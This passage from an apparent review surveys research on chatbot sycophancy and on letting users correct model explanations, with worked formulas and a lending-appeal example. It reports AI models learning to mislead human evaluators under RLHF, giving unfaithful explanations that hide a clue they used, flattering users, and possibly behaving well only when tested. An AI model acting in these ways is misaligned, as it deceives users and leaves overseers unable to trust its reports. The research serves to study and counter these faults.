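Some users have tried their own remedies. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, studied 3,600 posts and their comments from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. People tested the chatbot with ideas they knew to be bad, compared its answers with those of other chatbots, pretended that their own work was somebody else's, or told it to act as a critic. The study does not record whether these methods worked, and forum members who write about flattery have already noticed it. Noshin and colleagues also found people who wanted affirmation, often because they were isolated or dealing with trauma, and they argue against removing it altogether. A chatbot can acknowledge that someone is frightened without agreeing that her neighbours are spying on her, although the experiments with warm models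 suggest that it is hard to train a model to do this.

Making a model more stubborn can also make it less willing to correct its mistakes. Suppose the woman with two medicines tells a chatbot that its answer is wrong. It should stand by a correct answer if she has only a hunch, but reconsider if she quotes the patient leaflet. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, tested both abilities in four small open-weight models. Before any extra training, the models gave up a correct answer under pressure alone in 17–74% of cases, depending on the model. They corrected a wrong answer in 54–64% of cases when given evidence.

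The researchers then trained the models to resist pressure. Three of the four models gave in less often on all four sets of questions, but on three of those sets they also became less willing to accept at least one form of evidence. In the worst case, a Llama model gave in to pressure 33 percentage points less often on a fact-checking task, but accepted evidence-backed corrections about 50 points less often. On a set of questions about little-known people and works, the same model improved at both. Training both abilities together reduced the conflict but did not remove it. Ma and colleagues found that many of the same internal components were involved in giving in to pressure and in accepting evidence, which may be why it is hard to suppress one and keep the other.

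How the user presents her evidence also matters. Before the extra training, all four models accepted the same content 7 to 15 percentage points less often when it began with "I think" than when the researchers called it a reference note. If larger chatbots behave similarly, the woman would do better to paste the passage from the leaflet and label it as such than to present it as her own opinion.

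## Studies that join the two: feedback on explanations

Most feedback concerns a system's answer, but some researchers have let users correct the explanation instead, and then changed the model to match the correction. In *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning*, Teso, Stammer and colleagues (2022) describe this as a way to give users control, since people who understand a model can say what should change. But if developers only reward the explanations people like, training may favour convincing explanations over ones that are faithful to the model.

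### Editing the explanation

*Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015) describes an email program the researchers built to sort messages about hockey from messages about baseball. For each prediction, the program shows which words affected it and by how much. The user can add words, remove them, or drag a bar to make a word more or less important. The researchers call this explanatory debugging.

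The program estimates how likely word *n* is to appear in topic *c*:

$$\Pr(n\mid c)=\frac{p_{nc}+F_{nc}}{\sum_x p_{xc}+\sum_x F_{xc}}$$

*F* is the number of times the word occurs in messages with a known topic, and *p* is the number of imaginary occurrences added to that count, normally one per word. The sums run over all the words in the program's vocabulary. Dragging a bar changes *p*. Suppose the vocabulary has 50 words, which occur 100 times in total in each topic's messages. "Goalie" has appeared once in hockey messages and never in baseball ones, so its probabilities are 2/150 and 1/150, a ratio of two to one in favour of hockey. If the user raises the word's imaginary hockey occurrences to nine, the first probability becomes 10/158, and the ratio rises to about 9.5 to one.

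Kulesza and colleagues gave 77 people, none of whom had programmed beyond an introductory course, half an hour to improve a version of the program that had learned from ten messages. Forty used the full program, while the other 37 saw no explanations and could only label messages with the right topic. Those 37 labelled 182 messages each on average, compared with 47 in the full group, yet the full group's programs were more accurate at the end (0.85 against 0.77 on the F1 score, where 1 is perfect).

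That result came from programs that used only a limited list of words. When the researchers let the programs use every word in the labelled messages, the people who had only labelled did better, with 0.94 against 0.87. Editing explanations achieved more per action, so it suits someone with few examples or little time.

The full group also scored 52% higher on a test of how the program worked. But only the full group had a list of important words in front of them during the test, so their score partly measures how well they could read the list.

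### Right for the wrong reasons

*Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?* (2018) describes a similar exchange for models that are too complicated to edit by hand. If the prediction is wrong, the user supplies the right one. If the prediction is right but the explanation is wrong, the user corrects the explanation. In the second case, a thumbs-up would make things worse by rewarding the bad reason along with the right prediction.

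Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020), in *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, give the example of a network that recognised horses in photographs partly by a source tag in the bottom left corner. Correcting it takes four steps:

1. The network classifies a picture as a horse, and the software highlights the areas that influenced the prediction, including the tag.
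2. The user confirms that it is a horse but marks the tag as irrelevant.
3. The software stores the mark as a mask *A*, which is 1 for the marked area and 0 elsewhere.
4. The software retrains the network with an extra penalty for relying on the marked area.

Leaving out some weights and a standard term that keeps the parameters small, training minimises

$$\text{prediction error}+\lambda\sum_d\left(A_d\,\frac{\partial}{\partial h_d}\sum_k\log\hat y_k\right)^2$$

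Here *h* is the network's internal value for area *d*, and *ŷ* is the probability it gives to class *k*. The derivative measures how much the prediction would shift if that area changed slightly, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose one version of the network has an error of 0.10 and a sensitivity of 2 to the tag, while another has an error of 0.15 and a sensitivity of 0.1. Without the penalty, training favors the first version because its error is lower. With the penalty and λ set to 0.1, the totals are 0.50 and 0.151, so training favors the second.

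Another method works with any kind of model. The software copies the picture, replaces the marked part with random values, keeps the label "horse" and adds the copy to the training data.

The table shows accuracy in some of Schramowski's tests. The leaf tests used detailed light measurements of sugar beet leaves. The network had learned to detect disease partly from the gel under the leaves.

| Test | Without corrections | With corrections |
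|---|---|---|
| Clothing pictures with planted misleading pixels | 48% | 85% |
| Photographs, including the horses | 78% | 73% |
| Leaves on their original background | 99% | 95% |
| Leaves with the background replaced by an average of the full image | 50% | 82% |

Corrections lowered accuracy somewhat while the misleading clue was still present, and raised it once the clue was gone. The corrected leaf network in the last row did much better when the background no longer gave the answer away, so it must have changed what it relied on. This addresses the worry that a penalty on the explanation might only teach a network to keep the tag out of the highlighted area while still using it.

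In the tests on clothing and photographs, a simulation took the user's place and marked every irrelevant area correctly. A lay person can see that a tag in a photograph isn't part of the horse. But an applicant who was refused a loan doesn't know which of the lender's inputs predict repayment, and she has a reason to mark as irrelevant whatever counted against her.

### Explanations with and without a reply

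Kulesza's experiment can't separate the effect of explanations from the effect of being able to edit words, because its comparison group had neither. Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues separated the two in *No Explainability without Accountability*, which reports two experiments, each with 180 American crowdworkers. Each participant reviewed a model's predictions of the topic of 20 emails, again hockey or baseball. Half saw the three most influential words highlighted. Within each half, a third could give no feedback, a third could confirm or correct the topic, and a third could name the words that should have mattered.

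The first experiment used a weak model, with 76.5% accuracy. People who saw explanations were more frustrated with the model and trusted it less, while the opposite was true of people who could give feedback. Explanations without a way to give feedback were therefore the worst combination, but the researchers found no significant evidence that explanations increased frustration more when people couldn't give feedback. In their comments, participants mostly blamed the model's poor quality, which the highlighted words had revealed. Lower trust is a reasonable response to a poor model, so these ratings don't show that the explanations failed.

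The second experiment used a model with 94.4% accuracy. Neither explanations nor feedback significantly affected frustration, but people who had to suggest words without seeing the model's own words trusted the model less than people who got neither an explanation nor a chance to give feedback.

After the sessions, Smith-Renner and colleagues applied each person's feedback to the model:

| Feedback | Weak model | Strong model |
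|---|---|---|
| None | 76.5% | 94.4% |
| Correct topics | 83.6% | 95.1% |
| Words that should matter | 86.2% | 95.8% |

Seeing an explanation first changed these accuracies by less than 0.2 percentage points. Kulesza's participants may therefore have gained mainly from giving richer corrections. But unlike Smith-Renner's participants, they also saw the effect of each change as they worked.

The model stayed the same throughout Smith-Renner's sessions. The researchers had told people that it would be updated with their feedback after the 20 emails, and this was enough to reduce frustration with the weak model. A deployer could presumably reduce its customers' frustration in the same way by offering a correction form, even if nobody read the corrections.

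People also expected too much of the model. Among those who could give no feedback, 53% thought the weak model would now get right an email it had previously got wrong. One wrote that the model would "learn from it", though it had received no feedback. A customer who believes that a model corrects its own mistakes may not bother to report them.

### When the convincing explanation wins

All these corrections contained specific information about the model, whereas a rating of an explanation shows only that a person, or a program standing in for one, preferred it.

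*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) found that training with an imperfect reward taught models to persuade human evaluators even when the answers were wrong. The study also tested a perfect reward, given only if the answer was correct or the program passed every test. Correctness rose, but human approval rose only slightly or even fell. This reward did nothing to improve the explanations, and evaluators of the question-answering model often found them unconvincing and chose "unsure". A company that compared the two methods by approval could easily have picked the less accurate one.

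Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025), in *Truthful or Fabricated?*, studied how this kind of training affects faithfulness. They gave an 8-billion-parameter language model maths problems along with a "math book" that contained the solution, and told it not to use the solutions. In a second task, the model chose "his" or "her" for a sentence that mentioned an occupation, and was told not to rely on stereotypes. To check whether the model had used the solution or the stereotype anyway, they asked again with an unrelated solution in the book, or with a neutral word such as "person" in place of the occupation.

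Even before extra training, the model's accuracy on the maths problems was 18.1 percentage points higher when the solution was available, but the share of explanations that mentioned using it was only 1.6 points higher.

The researchers then had reward models score the answers. A reward model scores only the text, so its score can't show whether the stated reasoning produced the answer. The models tended to give lower scores to correct answers that mentioned using the book than to correct answers that didn't. When the researchers generated 16 answers to each question and kept the highest-scoring one, accuracy on the maths problems rose from 75.2% to 93.6%, while the rate of such mentions fell from 2.7% to 1.7%. Part of the rise in accuracy was a real improvement, because the advantage of having the solution shrank slightly. On the pronoun task, the occupation's influence on the answers clearly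 grew.

Ferreira and colleagues also trained the model to prefer high-scoring answers. They counted an explanation as unfaithful if the model gave the answer the clue pointed to, gave a different answer without the clue, and did not mention the clue. The table shows the share of unfaithful explanations, based on the majority answer from 16 attempts at each question.

| Training | Maths | Pronouns |
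|---|---|---|
| None | 27.2% | 14.1% |
| Scored by a small reward model | 34.0% | 9.8% |
| The same, with the remedy | 31.6% | 3.9% |
| Scored by a large reward model | 33.9% | 25.0% |
| The same, with the remedy | 32.5% | 11.7% |

Training made unfaithful explanations more common in three of the four comparisons and less common in the fourth, which used the small reward model on the pronoun task. The effect therefore depends on which explanations the reward model scores highly, and training on people's votes could have a different result.

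The remedy was to tell the reward model when an answer had relied on the clue. Before scoring an answer, the researchers ran the question again without the clue. If the model no longer gave the answer the clue pointed to, they added a sentence to the original answer saying that the model had used the clue. The reward model could then penalise use of the clue even when the original answer had hidden it. This worked well for pronouns, but the improvements for maths were small enough to be due to chance.

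It also requires someone to know which clue to remove. A lender could test whether a model relies on an applicant's district, but not whether it relies on a clue nobody has thought of. Because the added sentence lowers the score, training mainly discourages the model from using the clue. That is right for a forbidden input, but when the input is legitimate, such as arrears, an applicant needs the explanation to disclose that the model used it.

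### Scoring an explanation by the model's behaviour

A developer can also ignore whether people like an explanation and check whether it correctly predicts what the model does. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose training for this, as one form of what they call self-consistency. Language models normally learn from one answer at a time. Pres and colleagues want to score related answers together with a function φ, which is 0 if the answers fit each other and −1 if they don't. Training then maximises

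$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\phi(x_1,\dots,x_n,y_1,\dots,y_n)\bigr]$$

where 𝓛 is the ordinary training objective for the parameters θ, *x* are the inputs, *y* are the model's answers, and λ sets how much consistency matters.

For a chain of thought, a developer can set φ by changing the factor that the model gave as its reason and checking whether the answer changes. For example, if a chatbot gives the user's age as the reason for its advice about two medicines, but the advice stays the same when the developer changes the age, the explanation scores −1. The developer can run this test without knowing whether the advice was right.

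In an invented example, one explanation of the advice has an approval score of 0.9 but correctly predicts the model's behaviour in only two of ten changed questions, so its average φ is −0.8. A second explanation has an approval score of 0.6 but predicts correctly in nine of ten, so its average φ is −0.1. Their totals are 0.9 − 0.8λ and 0.6 − 0.1λ, so the second scores higher when λ exceeds about 0.43.

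Pres and colleagues discuss several objections:

- **Someone still has to define consistency.** They reply that it is easier to check whether two answers fit together than to write the right answer, and that language models can do much of the checking.
- **A model could score well by being useless.** For example, it could give answers so cautious that they never conflict. They recommend also rewarding helpfulness, or limiting how far the model can drift from its original behaviour.
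- **Consistency may make a model rigid.** They accept that it could harm performance where answers ought to depend on context, and they leave the size of this cost open.
- **Consistency can entrench a fault.** They cite Africa and Mani (2026), who found that consistency training can amplify sycophancy in models built for such experiments.
- **People are poor judges of it.** If people decide whether an explanation fits, plausible reasons may fool them again, so Pres and colleagues would use human feedback sparingly.

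They also consider the more speculative danger that a model under strong pressure to be consistent might develop a stable representation of itself, which could help it recognise when someone is testing it and behave better only then. They still think the training would, on balance, make models easier to oversee.

Changing only the named factor can give an unfair score, as with the applicant who has both a low income and arrears. She would still be refused without the arrears, so an explanation that cited them would score −1 even though they counted against her. The test can also miss a factor that is missing from the model's explanation. Ferreira's remedy can detect such a factor if someone suspects it, so a developer would do well to use both methods.

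*Position* argues for this training more than it tests it, but researchers have begun to try parts of it. Pres and colleagues cite Turpin and colleagues (2025), who trained models to mention the clues that influenced them, and Damani and colleagues (2026), who trained models to state a confidence that matches how often they are right. The second kind of training requires the correct answers, so it can't rely on consistency alone. Ferreira and colleagues warn that later preference training could undo such gains if the developer doesn't keep checking for faithfulness.

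### What an appeal could teach

A thumbs-down records only that somebody was dissatisfied, while a successful appeal usually comes with evidence and a finding about what went wrong. What a deployer can learn from the appeal depends on that finding.

| What the reviewer finds | What the lender could change |
|---|---|
| The missed payment belongs to a stranger with the same name | The file, and the way it matches records to people |
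| The model counted her district against her without good reason | The model, with a penalty for using that input |
| The arrears date from an illness that the form didn't ask about | The form |
| She narrowly missed the threshold and the reviewer made an exception | Perhaps nothing |

A lender that ignored these differences could make its model worse. Suppose it adds the first case to its training data as a wrongly refused applicant but leaves the stranger's missed payment in her file. The model would learn to give missed payments too little weight. If the lender corrected the file first, the model might learn nothing new, because it would have approved her anyway. The case is more useful as a sign that other people's files may contain the same kind of mistake.

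Appeals can also provide information that ratings don't. A lender doesn't normally find out whether the people it refused would have repaid. If it grants a loan on appeal, it can see whether the borrower repays and compare that with the model's prediction.

But appeals reveal only wrongful refusals, since people whom the lender wrongly approved don't complain. They are also likely to come from people with the time and confidence to make them. If a lender wrongly refuses 50 people in each of two towns, and 20 appeal successfully in the first town but only five in the second, the model will seem to have wrongly refused four times as many people in the first.

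An explanation affects which appeals people make, so an unfaithful one can prevent the feedback that would have exposed it. For example, if a lender tells an applicant that it rejected her because of her income when her district made the difference, she will check her payslips, and nobody will ask about the district.

The experiments on correcting explanations used sports emails, photographs and leaves, so they don't show how much a deployer could learn from appeals. A lender could measure this by retraining one copy of its model on the overturned decisions alone and another on the same cases with corrected files and the reviewers' reasons. It could then compare both copies with the original on later applicants whose repayments it can observe, and count how often the mistakes found on appeal recur. The legal rights to correction and human review concern the individual case, so a lender could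 respect them without doing any of this.
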